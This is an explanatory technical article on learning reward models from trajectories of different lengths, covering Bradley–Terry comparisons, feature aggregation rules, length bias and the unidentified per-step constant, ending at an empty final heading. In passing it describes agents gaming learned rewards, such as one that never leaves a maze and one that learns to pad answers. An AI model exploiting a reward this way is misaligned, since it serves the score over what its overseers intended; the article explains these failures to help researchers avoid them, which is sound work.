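# Learning reward models from trajectories of different lengths: summarising states and judging multi-step behaviour

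## Trajectories, rewards and the problem of unequal length

A reward model is a rule, learned from data, that gives behaviour a numerical score. Researchers use reward models in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the textbook version, someone writes the reward down in advance, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. But people can still tell a good attempt from a bad one, and a reward model learns from these judgements to score attempts that no person has watched.

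Attempts at a task vary in length, but many models that could score them accept only fixed-size inputs. Using such a model means choosing what information to keep from each attempt, and that choice affects what the model learns.

### States, features and returns

A state is the situation an agent is in at one step. The agent takes an action, the action leads to a new state, and the whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A stretch of a trajectory is a segment, or partial trajectory. A reward function r gives each state, or each state and action, a number saying how good it is. Adding these numbers up along a trajectory gives its return R, for which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has the formula

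R(trajectory) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. All the calculations below use γ = 1, so every step counts equally.

A raw state, such as a camera image or the position of every joint in an arm, can be unwieldy. Features are numbers that each describe one aspect of the state. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) work with a household robot that should keep a cup of liquid away from a laptop, where one useful feature is the horizontal distance between the two. They separate features of a state from features of a whole trajectory, and they score a trajectory by computing a reward from each state's features and summing these rewards. They also point out that the choice of features limits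 which rewards a robot can learn, however flexible the function that maps features to reward.

The running example is a kitchen robot described by two features: v is 1 when the robot is moving fast and 0 otherwise, and n is 1 when it is near a person and 0 otherwise. The true reward in each state is v − 5vn. Moving fast earns 1 because it gets work done, but moving fast near a person earns 1 − 5 = −4. A slow robot earns 0 wherever it is.

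| Trajectory | States (v, n) | Reward at each step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| B | (1,1), (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | −4, 0, 1, 0 | −3 |
| C | A twice over | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 |

In trajectory A, the robot slows down whenever someone is close. Trajectory B has only one dangerous moment, at the start. Trajectory C has double the return of A only because it lasts twice as long. Whether the extra length should count in C's favour depends on the task, and a model that rewards length when it should not has a length bias.

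### Learning a reward from comparisons

The robot's owner does not have the formula v − 5vn, but can ask somebody to watch two trajectories and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Contractors could also call a pair equally good or say that they could not compare it, and the researchers dropped the pairs that could not be compared. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots came close to the performance of robots trained on the true reward.

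To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength p and assumes that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e raised to a score R, so that scores can be negative, and divide top and bottom by the strength of A, we get

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

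The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. For the kitchen robot, σ(2 − (−3)) = σ(5) ≈ 0.993, so a judge who followed the true reward with this much noise would pick A over B about 99.3% of the time. The gap between C and A is only 2, so the same judge would pick C over A about 88% of the time.

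The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change them. Learned scores therefore have no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled theirs before training an agent on them.

Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters until the choices that people actually made become probable. The usual measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

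loss = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

with P the model's probability for A, and μ equal to 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and ½ for a tie. A model that gives A and B the same score has P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.693 whichever one the person picks. A model that has found the true returns has a loss of 0.007 if the person picks A, but 5.007 if the person picks B. One careless click can therefore weigh heavily. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example that lowers P from 0.993 to about 0.944, and the loss from an unexpected choice of B falls to about 2.88.

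A more basic worry is whether people compare clips by adding up the reward within each one, as most researchers assume when they apply the formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe two clips of a car at high speed. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it; in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened by the time the clip ends. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. Regret predicted human choices better than summed reward in a delivery game that they ran with online workers. The two accounts agree when both trajectories start in the same state and run to their end in an environment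 without randomness, but they can differ on short clips.

The other common method is regression on known scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists it and Bradley–Terry as the two main approaches for language models. Annotators mark each answer for qualities such as coherence and correctness, and the model learns to minimise the mean squared error between its outputs and the marks. Suppose a model scores A, B and C at 1, −1 and 4. The squared errors against the true returns are 1, 4 and 0, with a mean of about 1.67, even though the order is right. Christiano and colleagues tried both methods, using exact total rewards as the known scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale. On Atari video games, where they clipped the rewards, which removed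 that difficulty, neither method won consistently.

### Why lengths differ, and why it matters

A and B are easier to compare because both have four states. Knox and colleagues, like many others, assume that the two segments in a comparison have equal length. In other datasets, the lengths can differ. Some tasks end on success, as in MountainCar, a standard test problem where the trajectory ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. Others end on failure, as in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and the trajectory ends when the pole tips too far. A segment cut from the end of a recording may be short. A language model's answer can be one word or several pages long.

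The point at which a trajectory ends can also reveal information about the reward. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and imitating experts, a method can solve MountainCar or CartPole by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. A positive reward at every step encourages the agent to keep going as long as possible, as CartPole requires, while a negative one encourages it to finish quickly, as MountainCar requires. A method can therefore look competent having learned almost nothing else. For this reason, several of the library's algorithms do not run on tasks of variable length by default. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable length from their experiments for the same reason. Where a simulated robot's fall would have ended the trajectory, they let it continue and imposed a penalty. This is sensible for a benchmark, but less helpful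 for tasks that have a natural end, such as a kitchen robot washing the dishes.

A plain neural network needs inputs of a fixed length because its first layer multiplies the input by a table of weights that has one column for each input number. A and B each have four states with two features per state, so a network built for them has eight columns. C has sixteen numbers, and half of them would have no corresponding weights. Recurrent networks and transformers, the designs behind most language models, accept sequences of varying length, but they must still reduce each sequence to one score. In the standard reward model for text, a final layer computes that score from a single vector, the network's internal representation at the last word-piece.

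Designers have four remedies:

- They can cut trajectories into segments of equal length.
- They can pad short trajectories with blank steps and join all the states into one long vector.
- They can summarise the states in a fixed-size vector, for instance of sums or averages.
- They can score each step separately and combine the scores.

Trajectories are cut for human as well as technical reasons. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses segments of fixed length because people struggle to compare long trajectories reliably. Choosing that length involves a trade-off. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per frame. *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on segment comparisons without a reward model, derives a similar trade-off in terms of error. If a judge can view N steps in each round, segments of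 length L yield N/(2L) samples. With 1,000 steps, that is 500 samples at length 1 and ten at length 50. With very short segments, the result depends heavily on the judge's guess about what the final state will lead to, and more data does not correct a bad guess. Longer segments give the guess less weight, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate is noisier.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of cutting them into segments, on the grounds that summed reward over short segments is a poor stand-in for human judgement. This makes credit assignment (working out which steps made a trajectory good or bad) harder.

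Padding needs a filler value that differs from every real state. In the kitchen example, (0,0) would not work because it already represents a slow robot with nobody near, and B contains that state. Text models use a special filler symbol and a mask that marks which positions are real.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, summarise each trajectory as the sum of its features, which has the same number of entries whatever the trajectory's length. Christiano and colleagues score each step and add up the scores before applying the Bradley–Terry formula.

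### Training an agent and judging finished behaviour

A reward model can supply the reward while an agent trains, or it can rank and judge completed behaviour. With language models, this judging is often done by best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N answers and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. Giving better answers higher scores is enough for this use.

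Training requires more, particularly when the agent needs a reward at every step. Taranovic and colleagues show why a model that scores segments well may fail here. Comparisons constrain only the sum of rewards over a segment, and many different step rewards give the same sum. Trajectory A's return of 2 comes from the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, but 0, 1, 0, 1 would also give 2. Comparing A with another trajectory whose score is fixed would produce the same result in both cases. Yet an agent trained on 0, 1, 0, 1 would learn to linger beside people and never hurry. Taranovic and colleagues therefore use whole segments in training too, and their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated manipulation and walking tasks.

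A reward model can rank every output correctly and still train an agent slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the model gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs that the agent is likely to produce. For example, if a model correctly ranks three outputs but scores them −1 for B, 0.51 for A and 0.52 for C, an agent that already avoids B gets almost no signal about whether to prefer A or C. If it produces A and C equally often, the variance of its reward is 0.000025. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger. Their experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters agreed with the theory, and some less accurate reward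 models led to faster training.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *RewardBench 2*, which tested more than a hundred reward models on picking the right answer from a set, usually one correct answer among four. Accuracy correlated closely with success in best-of-N selection. It was a useful but insufficient guide to success in training, because results could drop sharply when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different model families.

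## Building a fixed-size summary and fitting a model to it

To summarise each trajectory as a fixed-size vector, the designer chooses features that describe a single state, chooses a rule for aggregating each feature over the trajectory, and brings the results to a common scale. The designer then fits a model to people's judgements and uses it to score new trajectories. The order matters because later steps cannot recover information that an earlier step discards.

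### Choosing the features

Most designers write features by hand, and it is hard to know when the list is complete. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a routine for non-experts. The designer lists every objective of the task and asks why each one matters, until no more basic objective emerges. For a car journey, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes are both ways to reduce cost, and avoiding traffic is a way to save time. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as the trip's cost in dollars, its duration in seconds or, as a stand-in for collisions, its peak acceleration.

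Such lists usually contain duplicates. Shi and Knox draw arrows from causes to effects and count a quantity as covered if the designer measures it or has covered everything that directly causes it. If the causal links are known, a standard network-flow algorithm can then find a minimum set of measurements that covers the whole list.

A missing feature does more harm than a redundant one. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot without the right feature can misinterpret guidance and behave in ways nobody wanted. They let a person teach the feature directly. For example, the person holds the robot's arm above a laptop and leads it away, and the robot learns a feature whose value falls all along the path. A path of ten states gives 45 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value, without the person having to assign any values.

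The kitchen robot shows how easy it is to omit a necessary feature. Its true reward, v − 5vn, depends on the product vn, which is 1 only when the robot moves fast near a person. The sums of v and n are both 2 in trajectory A and in trajectory B, so no model that receives only those sums can distinguish the safe run, A, from the dangerous one, B. Adding vn as a feature makes the two runs distinguishable, because it sums to 0 in A and 1 in B.

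### Aggregating each feature over the trajectory

A feature takes the values x₁, x₂, …, x_T over the T steps of a trajectory. The table shows the results of applying the common aggregation rules to the robot's speed feature v, which takes the values 1, 0, 1, 0 in A and repeats that pattern in C.

| Rule | Definition | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T | 2 | 4 |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + … | 1.81 | 3.00 |
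| Mean | sum divided by T | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | largest value | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | smallest value | 0 | 0 |
| Last value | x_T | 0 | 0 |
| Change from start to end | x_T − x₁ | −1 | −1 |
| Counts | number of steps at each value | two 0s, two 1s | four 0s, four 1s |
| Histogram | share of steps in each range of values | half and half | half and half |

Sums suit quantities that accumulate, such as fuel burned or dishes washed, and discounted sums suit cases where early steps should count for more. The mean suits tasks with no natural end. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests the maximum for drug discovery, where only the most effective compound matters, and the minimum for self-driving, where the worst moment matters most. A minimum can also measure how close two objects get. For example, *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement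 Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) includes the smallest distance two cars would reach within the next second if neither changed speed.

The last value is enough when only the outcome counts, as with clean dishes. The change from start to end is fairer when some kitchens start dirtier than others. Counts and histograms help when a particular value is good and both higher and lower values are bad. For example, if the robot should stay one metre from people, a mean distance of one metre could come from a robot that stays one metre away or from one that swings between zero and two metres.

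Tang and colleagues apply these rules to rewards rather than features, and their experiments show how much the choice of rule can change behaviour. They trained a simulated lunar lander several times with the same rewards but different rules. The discounted sum produced a smooth descent. The maximum produced aggressive thrusting and a greater risk of hard landings, while the minimum produced a cautious approach. When they subtracted the variance of the rewards from the discounted sum, the lander stayed in the air, because every landing, good or bad, brings an extreme reward that raises the variance.

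*How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) explains what each rule preserves when a network combines the features of a point's neighbours, whose number varies from point to point. With suitable features, a sum can preserve the whole collection, including repeats. A mean preserves only the proportions, and a maximum preserves only the fact that a value occurred. In the table, likewise, sums and counts separate A from C, while means and maxima do not. A designer can mix rules, for instance by taking the sum of one feature and the minimum of another.

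### Normalising and fitting

The entries of a summary vector can differ greatly in size. Over 5,760 steps, a feature between 0 and 1 can sum to 5,760, while an indicator of whether the run failed never exceeds 1. Fitting methods that adjust all weights in small increments work poorly on such inputs. The driving study therefore divides each feature by its largest value in the dataset, so that all lie between 0 and 1.

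For the kitchen robot, the sums of v and vn are (2, 0) for A, (2, 1) for B and (4, 0) for C. Dividing by the maxima, 4 and 1, gives (0.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0). On this scale the weights 4 and −5 reproduce the true returns of 2, −3 and 4. Using these weights on raw features requires first dividing the weights by the same maxima, which gives 1 and −5. Otherwise a fast step would earn 4, and the penalty of 5 for danger would barely outweigh it.

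The usual fit puts the model's scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the cross-entropy loss. Shi and Knox use a simpler approach, which assumes that the judge never errs. For a list of weights w and a summary vector Φ, w·Φ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A preference for A over B then means that w·(Φ_A − Φ_B) is at least 0, which rules out half of all possible weight vectors.

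Let w₁ be the weight on v and w₂ the weight on vn. Preferring A to B shows that w₂ is not positive, and preferring C to A shows that w₁ is not negative, but these choices don't determine the ratio between the weights. If the judge prefers six fast steps, one of them near a person, to staying slow throughout, then 6w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. If the judge also prefers staying slow to four fast steps with one near a person, then 4w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. The penalty for danger, −w₂, must therefore be between four and six times w₁, the value of a fast step, and the true figure is five. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights changes none of the choices.

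Shi and Knox invent the trajectories they ask about, so they can aim each question at the middle of the remaining region. The number of questions therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. But one mistaken answer can permanently cut away the true weights, and because no question repeats an earlier one, the answers would not reveal the mistake.

### When the summary loses nothing

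Suppose that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of its features, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features of state s. The return of a trajectory is then

R = Σ r(s) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·Φ

where Σ adds over all states in the trajectory. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum. A linear model on summed features therefore computes the return exactly, and the weights that someone fitted to whole trajectories also give the reward of a single state. With weights 1 and −5 on v and vn, B scores 2 − 5 = −3. The same weights give B's first state 1 − 5 = −4, as in the true reward.

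The identity still holds with discounting if the features and the return use the same discount. It fails when the features are averaged instead of summed and trajectories differ in length, because dividing by the length T rescales each trajectory by a different amount. To represent a fixed penalty per step, the model needs a feature that equals 1 in every state, and the sum of that feature is the trajectory's length.

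Even when the identity holds, the data may not determine the weights. If no trajectory in the dataset contained a fast step near a person, w₂ could take any value. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by penalising rewards that are very large or that change sharply from step to step.

Long trajectories also make each judgement less informative. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse an agent that learns from a fixed dataset with one noisy total score per trajectory. In the worst case, the number of trajectories needed to come within a given distance of the best return grows with the fourth power of their length, so doubling the length requires sixteen times as many. When comparisons replace scores, the number required by their guarantee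 grows at the same rate. However, their setting allows a different reward rule at every step, and a model that uses the same few weights at every step has less to learn.

The identity has long been used in reward learning. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a program to learn highway driving from an expert because they could drive but doubted they could write down the reward. They defined the feature expectations of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as the average discounted sum of the features it produces. By the identity, the policy's expected return is the dot product of w and this vector. If a learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's under every weight vector up to a fixed size. The learner can therefore match the expert's return to within ε without finding the expert's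 true weights.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used summed features to make learning from comparisons fast. They wanted to find many reward functions that fit the data, to see how uncertain the fit was. They first trained a network to turn each Atari screen into 64 features, partly through side tasks such as predicting the next screen or the time between two screens. They then froze the features, summed them over each of twelve demonstrations and stored the sums. After that, they could test a new set of weights with only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, without running the network again. An ordinary laptop produced 100,000 candidate reward functions in about five minutes, whereas the standard earlier method took more than ten hours to produce one. Agents trained on the average of the candidates beat the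 best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout they averaged 391 points, against 32 for the best demonstration.

A reward that is not linear in the original features can become linear in new ones, as the product vn showed. In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) point out that a reward for staying near a preferred value can be far from linear, but any reward over discrete features can be rewritten as linear. The kitchen robot has four possible states, so a trajectory's total reward is always a weighted sum of the number of times it visits each state. The true weights are 1 for fast and alone, −4 for fast near a person, and 0 for the two slow states. B visits each state once, so it scores −3.

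Counts lose only the order of the states, as Xu and colleagues prove in more general terms. But the summary can get very large. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible states, most of which will never appear in a modest dataset. Continuous features have to be put into bins first, which loses detail.

### Features that do not add up, and nonlinear models

A failure flag is 1 if something went wrong at any point in the trajectory and 0 otherwise. It is the maximum of a per-step indicator, not the sum, so a run with two failures still has a flag of 1. If the flag is treated as an ordinary feature and stays at 1 after a simulated patient dies at step 100 of 5,760, a per-step reward would apply the penalty 5,661 times. If the feature is 1 only at the step of the failure, and the trajectory ends there, it sums to 0 or 1 and the identity holds again. A change from start to end can be handled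 similarly, because it equals the sum of the changes between consecutive steps.

Learning what counts as failure from the flag alone is much harder. Ren and Xie consider a task in which each step succeeds or fails and the only label records whether every step succeeded. In the worst case, the number of trajectories any learner needs grows like 2 to the power of the trajectory length, which is about a million at 20 steps. A designer who can already detect failure avoids this problem, because only the flag's weight remains to be learned.

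Nonlinear models on a summary have the same problem as flags. Let V and D be the sums of v and vn, and suppose that a network has learned the score V − 5·min(D, 1), so that the first dangerous step incurs a penalty of 5 and later ones add no further penalty. Two fast steps near a person score 2 − 5 = −3, but feeding in each state separately gives −4 twice, or −8 in total. No fixed reward for the state can reproduce the score, because the first such step changes it by −4 and the second by +1. The network may therefore rank finished trajectories perfectly and still not provide a usable reward for a single state. If it was trained only on sums over hundreds of steps, single states are also unlike anything in its training data.

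*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) allows rewards to depend on a feature vector of the whole trajectory, and notes that the best policy may then have to depend on the past as well as the current state. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restores the usual setting by adding a running record to the state. The kitchen robot would keep V and D in its state and receive the change in score at each step as its reward. These rewards add up to the final score. But the network must now score unfinished runs, which training on complete runs does not prepare it to do.

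### Learning from imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the linear identity more fully than earlier work. If a linear model takes only summed features as input, the judge can compare lists of sums without anyone having to produce the trajectories. This matters where running an agent is slow, expensive or dangerous.

The method begins with two copies of Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The copies work through a fixed series of prompts to collect objectives, discard those they cannot measure from the environment's data, and write the rest as short Python functions. They also guess the range of each feature. If a feature lies between a and b at each step, its sum over H steps lies between Ha and Hb. Features that do not accumulate are an exception, so a failure flag keeps the values 0 and 1.

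An imagined trajectory is made by drawing one number per feature at random from these ranges. A question about pandemic policy might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. Some draws are impossible, such as one in which the kitchen robot takes two fast steps, three of them near a person. The researchers argue that judgements about impossible cases can still be informative about the weights. They let the two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, hoping to make the choice easier.

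For a judge without noise, they find the weights with a linear program, a standard method for satisfying many linear conditions at once. Each comparison of Φ₁ with Φ₂ adds one condition, with ε = 0.0001:

- w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ ε if the judge preferred the first trajectory
- w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≤ −ε if the judge preferred the second
- w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) = 0 if the judge called it a tie

The paper prints the second bound as ε, presumably by mistake, since that would permit the wrong order. Each weight must also lie between −1 and 1. Many weight vectors usually satisfy all the conditions, and the method uses the differences between them to choose the next question. For each candidate pair, it computes the smallest and largest score difference that the remaining weights allow. If one is negative and the other positive, the answer would eliminate some of the weights. Among such pairs, the method picks the one with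 the widest gap between the two values. For a noisy judge, it trains an ensemble of ten small networks and asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. Finally, it fits a single linear model to all the answers with the cross-entropy loss.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks, with two true reward functions for each. The tasks were setting COVID-19 restrictions over 192 steps, giving insulin to a diabetes patient over 5,760 steps, and controlling a fleet of autonomous cars on a highway over 300 steps. The true rewards were not all linear; one insulin reward squares a transformed logarithm of the patient's blood glucose. The researchers scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

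The main alternative was to ask the language model to write the reward function directly. The table shows four of the six targets. The first two columns of scores used the same plain-language description of the goals, one that a careful person could write. The language model wrote the reward function for the first column. For the second, it was asked to compare each pair three times, and the majority answer was used. For the last column, a simulated judge gave 2,000 noisy answers based on the true reward.

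| Target | Language model writes the reward | Weights learned from the language model's choices | Weights learned from the simulated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Insulin, first reward | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, second reward | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, second reward | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Learning from comparisons helps most where direct writing fails. With a more detailed description, drawn from the true reward's code, direct writing still scored no higher than 0.21 on the first reward of any task. But learning from comparisons also failed on the first traffic reward with the plain description, where the weights learned from the language model's choices scored close to zero and direct writing scored 0.27. Neither approach did well on the first pandemic reward with that description, although weights learned from the simulated judge's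 answers scored 0.73.

Much of the method's performance comes from the features. When the researchers skipped the design stage and sampled imagined trajectories from the raw observations, the score on the second insulin reward fell from 0.71 to 0.07. Raw observations contain many irrelevant numbers, and the method wasted its questions on them.

The true rewards apply to real transitions and cannot score an imagined list of sums, so the researchers fitted a translation that let the simulated judge do so. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for the test. The judge's answers therefore passed information about the test to the learner, which may inflate the results in the last column. The language model's choices did not depend on this translation. No people judged imagined trajectories in the study, and the researchers leave open whether people could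 do so sensibly.

### Summed features against joined ones

The same study compares two ways of presenting real trajectories to a neural network. One baseline sums the features over the trajectory. The other joins the features of every step into one long vector, which keeps their order and timing. According to the appendix, both use the same trajectories, labels, training settings and network design (two hidden layers of 64 units).

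If each step of the insulin task contributes its 96 observed numbers, the summed input has 96 entries and the joined input has 552,960. The first layer then needs about 6,000 weights for the summed input and 35 million for the joined one, with only a few thousand comparisons to set them. The joined version would probably need more data, and the results suggest that it does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their own method needed far fewer preferences than the joined baseline and tended to match or beat the summed one.

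Two problems make this weak evidence for summing. The researchers rescaled the sums to a common range but left the joined features raw, and inputs of very different sizes can saturate a network's units so that they barely respond to training. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rescaling. The paper also describes the joined baseline in two incompatible ways. The appendix describes a network that reads the whole joined vector and returns one score, while the main text describes a model of single transitions that can serve directly as a reward function. The second kind of model scores each step with the same small set of weights, so it would not have the huge input layer that makes joining look so inefficient.

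## How the treatment of length changes what is learned

Summing the step scores in a trajectory gives a total that depends on length as well as quality. The sum favours longer trajectories if every step scores above zero and shorter ones if every step scores below zero. Averaging removes this bias, but it also discards information that an agent may need about when to stop.

### Length bias in sums, averages and soft extremes

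Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, encountered the problem while training language models. Judges compare whole texts, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the researchers wanted a reward for each token. They built a network that gives each token a reward between 0 and 1, combined the rewards into one score per text, and trained the network so that the scores reproduced the judges' ranking.

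Their example compares a text of 5 tokens with one of 15, where every token has a reward of 1. The rewards sum to 5 and 15, and in the Bradley–Terry formula this gap of 10 gives the longer text a more than 99.99% chance of winning, though the two differ only in length. Training can correct this, but the short text wins only if its average token reward is more than three times that of the long one. The network must therefore give low rewards even to decent tokens in long texts.

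The researchers compared the sum with three alternatives. In the table, r is the reward of a token, T is the number of tokens in the text, and C is the average length of the competing texts, which is 10 here. The factor C keeps the averages on the same scale as the sums. The parameter β controls how strongly the largest or smallest reward dominates, and the researchers set it to 2.

| Rule | Score of a text | 5 tokens | 15 tokens |
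|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ r | 5 | 15 |
| Average | (C/T) Σ r | 10 | 10 |
| Soft maximum | Cβ log Σ exp(r/β) | 42.2 | 64.2 |
| Soft minimum | −Cβ log Σ exp(−r/β) | −22.2 | −44.2 |

When every token in two texts of different lengths earns the same reward r, only the average gives the texts the same score. Yang and colleagues describe the soft minimum as free of interference from length, but in their formula it depends on length. For a text of T tokens that each earn r, the soft maximum equals C(r + β log T) and the soft minimum equals C(r − β log T). With β = 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, the length term outweighs any difference in rewards once one text is more than e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65 times as long as the other. The longer text then always has the higher soft maximum and the lower soft minimum, whatever the tokens are. Replacing the sum inside the logarithm with an average would remove the length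 term.

The researchers tested all four rules on summaries of news articles. An automatic measure called Meteor stood in for human judges when they trained the reward, and they evaluated the results with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. These are the scores for single-word overlap on two datasets:

| Training | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
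| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |
| Ordinary training, no learned reward | 38.88 | 31.79 |

Averaging beat summing by 0.24 and 0.35 points, which is more than the variation between repeated runs but small next to the gain of about two points over ordinary training. The way the researchers used the rewards may explain the small gap. The language model learned from reference summaries rather than from rewards for its own writing. The rewards, divided by the summary's total, determined how much each token counted, so a longer summary earned nothing extra at this stage.

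In another experiment, the language model wrote short prompts that help a second model classify text. All the prompts had five tokens, so sum and average were equivalent and the results provide no evidence about length bias.

In January 2025, Yang and colleagues added a note on their follow-up work. An eight-billion-parameter language model scored 49.3 on the Arena-Hard benchmark after training with token-level rewards, against 36.6 after training with a single reward per answer. This result supports rewarding parts of an answer but does not compare aggregation rules. The follow-up work proposes rewarding each semantically complete stretch of text instead, because single tokens had proved too fine a unit.

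### The constant that equal-length comparisons cannot reveal

Length causes more trouble when an agent trains on the step scores. Suppose a robot in a maze earns −1 per step until it reaches the exit. A 3-step route returns −3 and a 10-step route returns −10, so the short route is better. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the returns to 3 and 10, so the long route becomes better, and the best policy is never to leave the maze.

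Adding a constant c to every step raises a trajectory's return by cT, where T is its length. The gap between two trajectories therefore changes by c(T₁ − T₂), which is zero if their lengths are equal. If c is 2, two 3-step clips from the middle of the maze both score −3 before the change and 3 after it, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even split in both cases. Knox and colleagues show that no number of such comparisons can distinguish a reward that sends the agent to the exit from one that keeps it inside. The constant is harmless only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make their tasks run for a fixed time.

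Comparisons between routes of different lengths reveal the constant c added to each step's reward, provided that the model sums those rewards. If a judge picks the 3-step route over the 10-step route, the original reward gives that choice a probability of σ(7) ≈ 0.999, and the shifted reward gives it 0.001. Averaging removes this information, because adding c to every step adds c to every average. Both routes average −1 before the shift and 1 after it. If a designer fits a model on averages and then trains an agent on the sum of the model's step scores, the comparisons have not determined whether the agent should finish quickly or take more steps. The network's design may determine this unintentionally. For example, the token rewards of Yang and colleagues are never negative, so an agent that added them up would never lose reward by writing more.

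In a linear model on summed features, the constant is the weight on the feature that equals 1 in every state. Leaving this feature out sets the constant to 0, so any state whose other features are all 0 gets a reward of 0. This is right for the kitchen robot, whose slow steps are worth nothing, but would be wrong in the maze, where each step has a reward of −1.

Other ways of choosing the constant also involve hidden assumptions. Knox and colleagues note that earlier researchers normalised the scores, squashed them into a fixed range or penalised large weights, without discussing what this implied about when a task should end. If every step in the maze earns −1 and the designer centres the scores on zero, each step then earns 0 and the robot gains nothing by finishing sooner.

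Their own study shows how much the constant can harm the learned policy. People compared three-step drives by a delivery van, which pays for fuel on every move. In the first 1,437 preferences, both drives in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. Policies trained on rewards from the summed model did worse than random driving every time. The researchers then collected comparisons in which only one drive finished, or one finished sooner than the other. With the full set of 1,812 preferences, the summed model also led to near-optimal driving.

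Trajectories of unequal length help only if the judges account for length as a sum of per-step rewards would. If they prefer long answers because these look thorough, the fitted per-step constant will rise to match that preference, and an agent trained on the resulting reward model will learn to pad its answers.

### Agents that linger and agents that quit

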